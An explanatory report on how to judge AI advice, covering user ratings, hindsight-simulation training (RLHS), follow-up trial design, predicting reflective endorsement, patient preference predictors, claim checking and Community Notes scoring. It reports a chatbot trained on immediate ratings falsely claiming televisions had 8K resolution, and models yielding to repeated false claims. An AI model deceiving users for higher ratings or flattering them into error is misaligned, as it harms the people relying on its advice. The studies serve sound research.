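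A plausible reason for the difference is that someone who sends a scripted message and loses a friend can see the damage and regret it, while someone who wrongly comes to believe that the neighbors are spying on them will judge the conversation in light of that belief. They may even be grateful for the conversation. A later rating can't correct for this, because the person still holds the false belief.

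The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. The classifier identified distorted actions partly from expressions of regret, and false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", so some of the difference in approval comes from how it sorted the conversations. Users also rated whole conversations, presumably often before the consequences were clear, and Anthropic notes that people who leave ratings may not be typical.

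This also makes it hard to interpret a study that finds no regret. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that users of personalized chatbots did not regret their decisions or the information they had shared any more than a control group did. Personalization may have done no harm, or users may not have noticed the harm. An evaluator can reduce the uncertainty by checking people's beliefs against outside evidence and by recording their goals before they receive advice. If a person's judgments change, deciding which ones should count requires a theory of considered preferences.

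If users approve of disempowering conversations, training on their approval might produce more of them. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a *preference model*, also called a reward model. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers that the preference model scored highest. Selecting from more answers gives the preference model more influence, but it did not substantially change the share of selected answers that were disempowering.

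The preference model therefore didn't prevent disempowerment, but it also didn't encourage it as strongly as the raw user ratings might suggest. The AI grader in this test was noisy. Adding a phrase such as "but you know best" sometimes changed its verdict on otherwise identical advice.

### Training on simulated consequences

Developers can't wait years to find out whether each piece of advice was good, and it would be unethical to let people suffer bad outcomes just to collect their ratings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the consequences instead. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and it works as follows:

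1. A user, or a language model playing one, asks the chatbot for advice and makes a decision.
2. A *world model*, an AI model that predicts what happens next, simulates the result of that decision.
3. An evaluator sees the result and judges which of two conversations served the user better.
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give advice like that in the preferred conversation.

Ordinary training on human feedback leaves out the simulation, so evaluators have to predict the consequences themselves. If U is the total value of the consequences to the user, the two kinds of rating estimate different things:

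Immediate rating: E[U | the user's beliefs after the conversation]

Hindsight rating: E[U | the world model's beliefs about the situation]

The chatbot can raise an immediate rating by giving the user false hopes, but it can't raise a hindsight rating this way if the world model makes its prediction without seeing what the chatbot told the user. Simulation can therefore help even if the world model is often wrong.

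Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the chatbot admits this, the customer leaves and rates the conversation 3 out of 5. If it lies, the customer buys a television and rates the conversation 5, so training on immediate ratings rewards the lie. Now suppose the customer rates the conversation after a world model simulates what happens at home, and the simulation wrongly shows an 8K picture 20% of the time. The deceived customer gives 5 in those cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, while honesty still gets 3. Lying would score higher only if the world model were wrong more than half the time.

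Liang and colleagues trained chatbots in a simulated shop much like this one. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a product with the feature, it was the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid. Language models played the customers and evaluators during training.

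A chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. In one conversation, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on hindsight ratings led to lower satisfaction, 0.41, but higher true utility, 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the researchers replaced the large world model with the small model they were training.

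They then tested two chatbots with 200 people, who rated the conversation before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
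| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

This is good evidence that hindsight helps when the outcome is a single fact that someone can check soon afterwards. Career and medical decisions are harder to simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold in many stages.

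They also prove a result about how much of the future an evaluator needs to see. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the value of a step ranges from r_min to r_max, then judging two options by N steps of consequences changes the difference between them by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

For a purchase whose faults show within days, this error quickly becomes negligible. For a career, suppose each step is a year and γ is 0.95. After ten years of consequences, the error could still be as much as 0.95¹¹, or 57%, of the largest possible difference. It takes 58 years for that limit to fall below 5%.

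The formula covers only the consequences that the simulation leaves out, not mistakes in the ones it includes. Those mistakes are likely to grow as the horizon lengthens, as AI forecasting errors did in the Freeciv experiments.

The world model may also make the same mistakes as the chatbot. If both learned from the same books that everyone should follow their passion, people who do will tend to have good careers in the simulation, and training will reinforce the advice. Hiding the conversation from the world model doesn't prevent this.

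People usually see only the consequences of the choice they made. In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they never learned whether they had missed a suitable product. Similarly, someone who decides against nursing on a chatbot's advice never finds out how nursing would have gone. Hindsight ratings could therefore favor overly cautious advice, unless the simulation also shows the alternatives. The theory also treats the user's preferences as fixed, but several years in a new profession can change what a person wants.

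### Designing a follow-up

Simulated consequences eventually need to be checked against real ones. For example, a public employment service might want to know whether a chatbot's career advice leaves people better off after a year.

Before the conversation, participants would write down what they want from their work and rate their current situation against that list. A year later, they would rate their situation against the same list and say whether they still agree with it, so the service can tell if their standards have changed. The service would also collect employment and pay records, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the advice.

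People may not remember how much they relied on the chatbot. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 140,000 prompts from 52 people and found that these people were often unaware of how much they relied on AI for personal judgments, and unhappy about it when they saw the results. The service could therefore show a random half of participants their original conversation before asking for their final rating.

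A study's control group determines what the study can show. A hobby conversation, as in the British trial, isolates the effect of discussing a problem. With a waiting list, the comparison is between the chatbot and no help, which is an easier standard to beat. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (2026) describes a trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms more than a waiting list did. That result can't show whether the chatbot was better than another form of support.

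Researchers can also ask people to stop using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break made people less lonely, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed. This effect would not show up in a trial that compares one chatbot conversation with another. The employment service already offers help from human advisers, so its most useful comparison is between people randomly offered the chatbot and people offered the usual help.

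**Timing.** The service would ask people immediately, after three weeks, after six months and after a year. Three weeks is long enough to learn whether they applied for anything, and a year gives some idea of whether a new job suits them. The service should name the one-year result as the main one in advance, so that nobody can later pick the most flattering date. By the time those results arrive, it will probably be using a newer chatbot. If the early answers predict the one-year results, the service could use them as surrogates when judging the newer chatbot, though, as with any surrogate, the old relationship may no longer hold.

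**Sample size.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people, where d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations.

| Smallest effect, *d* | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |

An effect of 0.1 would move the average person past 54% of the control group. That is small, but worth having if the chatbot serves millions of people. Adjusting for each person's starting score reduces the number of people needed. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.6, the number falls by 36%, to about 1,005 per group.

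The required sample counts only people who answer at the end, so the service has to recruit more to allow for dropout. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants for two to three weeks, and paid a higher hourly rate for the follow-up. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI, or 37%, remained after roughly a year. If the employment service kept no more than that share, it would need to recruit about 2,700 people per group.

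Recruiting more people doesn't help if those who drop out differ from those who stay. Suppose half of each group answers, and among those who do, 60% of the people offered the chatbot say they are better off, compared with 50% of the control group. If only 40% of the missing chatbot group and 50% of the missing control group are better off, the true difference is zero. Equal dropout in the two groups therefore doesn't rule out bias. If 95% of each group had answered, with the same percentages better off, the chatbot group would be at least 4.5 points ahead regardless of the missing people's outcomes.

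The service should also analyze everyone according to the help it offered them, including people who never opened the chatbot. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) did this in a trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students, and still found some benefits. Comparing only the people who followed the advice with those who ignored it would bring back the problem the hobby group exposed.

*Living with AI Companions* corrected statistically for dropout, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people leave. The service could check those assumptions by choosing a few hundred of the missing people at random and spending much more on reaching them, by phone or in person. Their answers would show whether the people who left had fared worse than those who stayed.

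## Predicting what a person would endorse on reflection

If advice can change how people judge it, an evaluator needs a standard other than their current opinion. One candidate is *reflective endorsement*, or what a person would approve of after getting relevant information and time to think. An AI evaluator could try to predict this when the advice is given, instead of waiting years for a follow-up.

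What a person would endorse on reflection is different from what they will say later and from what is good for them. Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot whether to become a chef. Five years after switching, she may say she is glad she did, partly because she has come to share other chefs' values. If she had first worked in a kitchen for a month and seen what chefs earn, she might have decided to stay an accountant. She could be wrong in either case about which career is better for her.

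If an evaluator predicts what a person will later think of working in a kitchen, it can check the prediction by waiting. Having similar people work in a kitchen for a month would give some idea of what she would think if she were well informed. Observation alone can't show what is good for her, because that also requires a theory of what makes a life go well.

### Ideal advisers and extrapolated volition

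According to *ideal-adviser theories*, what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want for you. *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a Metapsychology review of the philosopher Peter Railton's essays, quotes his version. In it, A+ is an actual person, A, given full factual information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, which may differ from what A+ wants for himself. For example, A+ might love proving difficult theorems but know that A never learned algebra and would hate proving them.

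Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, doubts that A+, the fully informed version of A, could compare all the lives open to A. To do so fairly, A+ would have to know what each life is like from the inside. But for some Amish people, part of what their life is like is not knowing what the outside world offers, and A+ does know. If A+ lived each life in turn, memories of the earlier ones would change how A+ experienced the later ones. If A+ forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, it isn't clear that A+ could weigh them sensibly.

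Connie Rosati raised a related objection in a 1995 paper. As Norlin (1995) summarizes it, she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A version of the person who has absorbed everything about every possible life may have become so different that the actual person has little reason to take their advice. Informing the person in different ways could also produce different advisers, who might disagree.

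These are serious objections to using an ideal adviser to define a person's good. They matter less to an evaluator who wants help with particular decisions, because a theory can be useful without ranking every pair of lives. All the informed versions of the accountant would presumably warn her about a restaurant that is going bankrupt, even if they disagreed about whether cooking suits her.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed having an AI predict what all of humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. In an example on the discussion site LessWrong, Fred asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond he wants is in box B. Extrapolating his volition means working out that he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

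Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, has the AI act on these wants only to the extent that most people's wants would agree. It presents the proposal as a goal for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident they can align it with complicated targets. An evaluator today would have to attempt something smaller, such as predicting what one person would say after spending a few hours studying a specified set of facts and arguments.

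### Simulating particular people

The smaller task has four steps:

1. Gather evidence about the person.
2. Specify the reflection: what information the person would get, from whom, and how long they would have to think.
3. Predict the judgment they would reach.
4. Check the prediction against people who have actually gone through something similar.

Researchers have made the most progress on gathering evidence. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from childhood to political views. The participants also answered a long social survey. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received each person's material and predicted their answers to survey questions it had not seen. Two weeks later, the participants answered the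 same questions again.

| Source of the predicted answer | Share matching the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| AI given demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| AI given the interview | 69.4% |
| AI given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations closed two-thirds of the gap between always giving the most common answer and matching participants' own consistency. People often divide the AI's accuracy by that consistency instead, which turns 72.8% into 92%. This is less informative because always giving the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale.

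A shorter interview might do nearly as well, since accuracy was still 67.1% when the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript. The interviews didn't help with games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with someone else. In those games, none of the simulations were more accurate than assuming that everyone made the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture the values people express but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

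*Digital twins*, which are AI models of particular people, have done less well on unfamiliar questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared them with the same people in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations based only on demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. The twins did somewhat better at telling people apart, but the correlation between their answers and those of the people they modeled was still only 0.20.

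Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, though other models they tried, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. Park and colleagues used a newer model, and their simulations matched the real person more often than they matched a generic simulation, whereas Peng's twins were closer to the generic one. The questions may also explain some of the difference. Park's were similar in kind to the survey answers the AI had already seen, while Peng's covered new situations, as advice usually does, such as a company using an algorithm to hire people.

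The twins also tended to answer correctly when their human counterparts didn't know the answer. This makes it harder to simulate how reflection would change a person's views, because the twin is already partly informed before the simulated reflection starts. A twin that has the facts also doesn't necessarily respond to them as the person would.

### Predicting a change of mind

To test predictions about reflection, researchers need records of people's views before and after they reflect. Deliberative polls provide such records. Organizers survey a cross-section of the public, give participants balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the aim is to find out what the public would think if it could consider an issue more deeply.

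*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used the records of America in One Room, which brought together 526 registered voters in 2019. Five AI models played the voters and answered the survey before and after reading the briefing materials. The table shows the change in each group's hostility toward the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Actual voters | −0.21 |
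| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction and DeepSeek barely moved, while the other three models changed five to seven times as much as the voters did. The researchers then replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on topics like pasta and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini each became 0.75 points less hostile, so a model can appear to soften after deliberation even when it is given no relevant arguments.

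The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the voters also took part in structured discussions, while the models only read the briefing and had to reply with a single number. Newer models that can reason before answering might do better.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6-sol. In each debate, six simulated South Koreans, evenly split on a policy question, spoke in turn for three rounds. Between 35 and 50% of the agents changed sides. In five of the six models, the groups reached nearly the same final positions when the researchers hid the other speakers' remarks, which suggests that persuasion caused little of the change. Restating an agent's starting position in one line made it much less likely to change sides.

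Jang and colleagues also built agents from the survey records of 498 people in a 2017 deliberative poll about two South Korean nuclear reactors. With the models' extra reasoning turned off, these agents failed to reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. The researchers suggest using simulated debates to find arguments that people might raise rather than to predict what the public would conclude. An evaluator could do the same for the accountant by asking an AI for the facts most likely to change her mind and then showing them to her.

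### Patients who cannot speak

A patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia can't say what they want, so doctors usually turn to a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. This standard is called *substituted judgment*.

Relatives often wrongly predict what medical treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on the same team's 2006 review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma, and surrogates predicted their answers correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

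Shalowitz and colleagues compared the surrogates with a crude rule based on opinion surveys. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they would have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and don't want it otherwise. On the same set of cases, which were easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed improving on such rules with a *patient preference predictor*, which would use large surveys to find out what similar people want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first one built with machine learning, using data on 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its three versions predicted whether participants would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. All three were more accurate than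 the participants' partners, including one that used only demographic data.

A predictor like this can be accurate and still seem disrespectful. Shalowitz and colleagues imagine finding that 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's disease. If doctors followed that prediction, a man in the other 10% would get the wrong treatment. A man in the majority might also object to his doctors deciding based on his ancestry and education instead of his own reasons. Philosophers call this the problem of naked statistical evidence.

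How strong this objection is depends on what autonomy means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes two conceptions. If autonomy means making one's own decisions, no prediction preserves it, whether made by software or a spouse. If it means receiving treatment that fits one's values, a more accurate predictor supports it better, though patients who are unusual for their group may still fare worse.

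In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded to the objection by proposing a language model further trained on the patient's own emails, medical records and other writing. They have not yet finished or formally tested a detailed prototype. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), they write that about 85% accuracy would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. The 85% comes from an earlier version of Park and colleagues' study, where it was accuracy divided by people's own consistency. The surrogates' 68% is plain accuracy. The comparable figure for Park's interviews is now 69.4%, on survey questions that were mostly not about medicine.

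Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a model can't do what its designers want. If the patient's writing reveals a relevant preference, the family should read the original, with its date and context, because the model poorly distinguishes a joke from a solemn promise. Otherwise, the model will fill the gap with general patterns, in words that sound like the patient's. Marchegiani would instead have AI search the patient's writing and show the family relevant statements word for word.

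Showing the original statements is a clear improvement, but much useful evidence is indirect. In Park and colleagues' study, participants' interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. A family might miss an inference that depends on several scattered remarks. A predictor could suggest the inference and quote the remarks, as long as the family checks that they support it.

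Researchers also disagree about what these systems should predict. Suppose a patient would have refused an intravenous drip only because of a morbid fear of needles. Earp and colleagues agree with the philosopher Schwan that the predictor should follow the patient's deeper values and recommend the drip. But studies score surrogates and predictors against the choices people say they would make, so they would count that recommendation as an error even if it matched the patient's deeper values.

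### What can stand in for an answer

No experiment can fully validate a prediction about what a person would endorse on reflection. If the prediction is about a patient's wishes, the patient may die without confirming it, or recover but be changed by the illness. Researchers can ask healthy people about hypothetical illnesses, but their answers may change later. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their wishes unpredictably.

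Similar problems arise with people who can speak. The accountant can spend a month in a kitchen, but she can't take in everything relevant to the decision, and the month may change what she wants. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people in new situations often form their preferences by reflecting, rather than simply discovering ones they already had. If so, there may be no single correct prediction before a person starts reflecting, because different conversations could lead them to different conclusions.

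Deliberation experiments can show how wide that range is. The evaluator records its predictions, and researchers then give two random groups the same arguments in opposite orders. If the groups reach different conclusions, the evaluator should report a range. If they agree, and another week of thought changes little, it is more reasonable to assume that further reflection would also change little. A third group should answer twice without new information, because about a fifth of the answers in Park and colleagues' study changed in two weeks anyway.

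Later regret provides some evidence about consequences nobody anticipated. But *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) suggests that people sometimes reconstruct their preferences as they experience those consequences, so a lack of regret may only mean that their standards have changed.

### When a prediction overrides or shapes the answer

A confident prediction becomes paternalistic when someone uses it to overrule a person they could have asked. If a career service believes the accountant would choose cooking after learning more, it can give her the information and ask. Enrolling her in cooking school because a model predicts this with 80% confidence would take the decision away from her, even if the prediction is right.

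When a patient is incapacitated, the pressure falls on the family. Earp and colleagues discuss critics who worry that distressed relatives will find it hard to resist a definite numerical answer, or will feel they have to prove it wrong. They reply that families could decline to use the predictor, and that a disagreement with it might reveal that a relative is putting their own interests first. They accept that such a disagreement could also add to the family's stress, and that only careful testing will show how often this happens.

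A prediction can also change the preference it is meant to predict. Under one proposal, AI would draft a person's *advance directive* for them to edit. This document records how they want doctors to treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. More people might then complete a directive, but some would probably sign the draft whatever it contained.

Waiting for the person's later judgment doesn't remove this problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement by the preferences a person has at the time of evaluation, so the answer depends on when someone asks and what has influenced the person by then. If a career service predicts that the accountant will be happy as a chef and shows her only cooking jobs, she may become a chef and be glad of it. The prediction will look correct even if she would have been equally glad to remain an accountant.

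A service can measure how much seeing a prediction influences people by recording a prediction for everyone but showing it to only a random half. Suppose the predictions match the later answers of 80% of the people who saw them and 65% of the people who didn't. Showing the predictions then accounts for 15 percentage points of the agreement, and the model's real accuracy is closer to 65%. The service could reduce the effect by asking people for their own answer before showing them the model's.

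## Grading the quality of reasoning and information

We can judge advice by how things went for the person who took it. This is harder with a newspaper article about a preschool expansion, because its thousands of readers want different things. But most of them have an interest in whether its facts are right and its conclusion follows. These are parts of the article's *epistemic quality*, which is how well a text, speaker or debate helps people reach true and well-supported beliefs. AI tools can check some parts of epistemic quality much better than others.

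| Part | What an AI tool can check now | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether sources support each factual claim | Important facts that the author omitted |
| Calibration (about 70% of the things someone calls 70% likely happen) | Past predictions with known outcomes | Vague predictions, and those still open |
| Fair use of evidence | Whether opposing sides get similar treatment | How much weight each side deserves |
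| Openness to correction | Whether someone abandons a known error, or a known truth under pressure | Who should give way when the answer is unknown |
| Readers' understanding | Very little from the text alone, so researchers have to test readers | Whether readers still understand years later |

### Checking claims one at a time

An AI claim checker usually works in four steps:

1. It splits the text into claims that can be true or false separately. An example in *CREDENCE* (2026) is a sentence reporting both a $50 billion stimulus and a fall in unemployment to 3.8%, which becomes two claims.
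2. It searches for evidence on each claim.
3. It grades each claim, for example as supported or not supported.
4. It combines the grades. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses a strict rule, under which the whole counts as supported only if every part does.

If an article passes only when every claim in it is judged true, a checker's occasional errors add up. A checker that is right about 95% of individual claims, with independent errors, would pass an entirely true article with ten claims only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. It is therefore better to show readers a grade for each claim than one verdict on the article.

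The accuracy of AI claim checking depends on the claims and the evidence, so no single figure describes it. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that even the way the evidence is organized in the model's input affects accuracy. A score from a test that supplies the right documents may not hold when the checker has to find them itself.

Even a perfect claim checker would miss errors of omission. Suppose an article about Boston's preschools correctly reports that they had no significant effect on later test scores, but leaves out their effect on college enrolment. Every claim would pass, but readers would get the wrong idea of the program.

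Experimental evidence suggests that mostly accurate claims can mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory, and used another AI model with web access to check its claims. When GPT-4o argued for the theories, 22.8% of its main factual claims were false, and participants' belief in them rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale.

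In a further experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims fell to 5.9%, or less than one false claim per conversation on average. Belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points, although about nine in ten of them were false. The remaining false claims may explain some of that rise, but choosing true facts selectively can also mislead people. To catch this, a checker would have to work out what relevant evidence is missing, and there is no list to check the answer against.

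Openness to correction is easiest to test when the right answer is known. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven language models in which a user kept insisting on a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. The models affirmed the statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, and some switched back and forth between affirming and rejecting it. Giving way to repetition is a fault, unlike giving way to a good argument, but a tester who doesn't know the answer to a disputed question will struggle to tell which has happened.

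### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes, on the social network X, relies on people's ratings instead of an AI's judgment. Volunteers write short notes adding context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm that decides this, as it worked when the program was still called Birdwatch. The algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*, where 1 is helpful and 0 is unhelpful:

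predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, i_u is how generously the rater rates notes, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The product of f_u and f_n is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash. The note's score is its intercept, i_n, which captures what the other terms leave unexplained. In the 2022 version, X showed notes that scored at least 0.40, labeled those at or below −0.08 unhelpful, and left the rest waiting for more ratings.

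The algorithm is not told anyone's politics. It chooses all these values together to minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values:

0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared viewpoints)

Because the penalty on intercepts is five times as large, the algorithm attributes approval to shared viewpoint wherever it can.

Suppose the baseline is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and the algorithm has already placed them at −1 (left) or +1 (right). Twenty people rate each of three notes:

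| Ratings from the left | Ratings from the right | Share rating it helpful | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 helpful | 9 of 10 helpful | 90% | 0.50 |
| 18 of 18 helpful | 0 of 2 helpful | 90% | 0.10 |
| 20 of 20 helpful | No ratings | 100% | 0.10 |

Only the note with support from both sides passes. For the second note, the left's ratings are 0.6 above the baseline and the right's are 0.4 below it. The midpoint is 0.1, and viewpoint accounts for the rest. The third note has no opponents, but the penalties still make the algorithm attribute most of the note's approval to viewpoint. An earlier version of the program, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful, would have shown all three.

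Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter (now X), also tested whether notes improved understanding. They randomly assigned users to see a misleading post with or without a note. In their final survey, people who saw a note that the algorithm had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim. This is better evidence than a helpfulness rating, though the survey measured only the immediate effect. When the researchers instead asked whether the post was "accurate", they found no significant effect, perhaps because some people thought it contained a larger truth despite the factual error.

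The score measures agreement across viewpoints, so a true note that one side rejects will stay hidden. Organized groups can exploit this. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note refuting a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy that was rated helpful within about three hours. The person who posted the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram followers to rate the note unhelpful, and a day later the note had lost its helpful status.

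*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) identifies another weakness, which is that the algorithm treats new raters as politically neutral until it has enough of their ratings, so their votes can look like support from across the political divide. The paper proposes giving more influence to raters whose past ratings tracked the estimated quality of notes. On notes with many ratings, this version needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard algorithm's accuracy. But the paper measures accuracy as closeness to the estimate from a larger set of ratings, because there is no agreed list of good notes.

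### Notes written by AI

X has let AI systems propose Community Notes since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues describe the largest of these systems, which their team built, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved. Its notes received only 22% of the ratings, partly because another model deletes notes that are starting to do badly.

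Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes from their own AI system with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. A smaller share of the AI notes reached helpful status (13% against 18%), but X had made the system wait until enough users flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and got fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker compared individual ratings, the AI notes scored about 10 points out of 100 higher among centrist and left-leaning raters, but only about 1 point higher among right-leaning raters. Raters also credited the AI notes with neutral language and good sources more often than the human notes.

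These results show that AI can write notes people like. Experts did not check in either comparison whether the AI notes were more accurate than the human ones. X's system also optimizes for approval. Its developers trained one of the writing models on notes that people had found helpful, and another model rejects drafts that raters are unlikely to approve.

Selecting for approval also affects which posts get a note. Before drafting a note, the system predicts which posts could receive a successful one. In the largest feed, this filter discards 83% of posts, including about a quarter of those on which a human-written note succeeded. A false post about a divisive subject may get no note because agreement on one seems unlikely.

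### Testing political even-handedness

Developers also grade their own models for political fairness. Anthropic does this with "Paired Prompts", which ask a model for the same kind of help from opposing political positions. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks for an argument that the law weakens it. An AI grader checks whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses either request.

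In November 2025, Anthropic published an automated version covering thousands of prompts. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched or outperformed its competitors. Anthropic released these results while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI", so the company had a commercial reason to want a good score. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 was less biased than its previous models (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025).

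Anthropic used Claude to grade the answers in its test of political bias, so it had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most about answers from Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 had sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. Using a second grader helped find this problem, but a person then had to read the answers to see what had gone wrong.

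Equal treatment is a reasonable standard for a chatbot that helps people argue for their own positions, but it is a poor measure of accuracy, because a model could write equally good essays for and against a claim that the evidence clearly refutes. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

### Scoring a commentator's track record

Newspaper columnists often make predictions, but few people count how many came true. Todd did this by hand for forecasts of AI progress. An automated version would collect a commentator's articles and extract every prediction. It would then turn each into a question with a deadline and a resolution rule, look up the outcome and compute a Brier score.

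Extracting the predictions requires more judgment than scoring them. Suppose a columnist calls ten events "likely" and seven happen. Reading "likely" as 90% instead of 70% would worsen the columnist's average Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25. The tool should therefore publish its reading of such words and let commentators correct it before the outcomes are known.

Many statements, such as "this policy will damage trust", are too vague to score. If a tool for grading commentators leaves them out, it rewards people who make precise predictions only when they are likely to be right, so it should also report how many predictions it couldn't score. Commentators who choose easy subjects will also look good unless the tool compares their forecasts with other people's on the same questions. Someone who forecasts elections well can still argue badly about schools.

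Community Notes already runs an automated track record for its AI writers. It calculates a hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes with enough ratings

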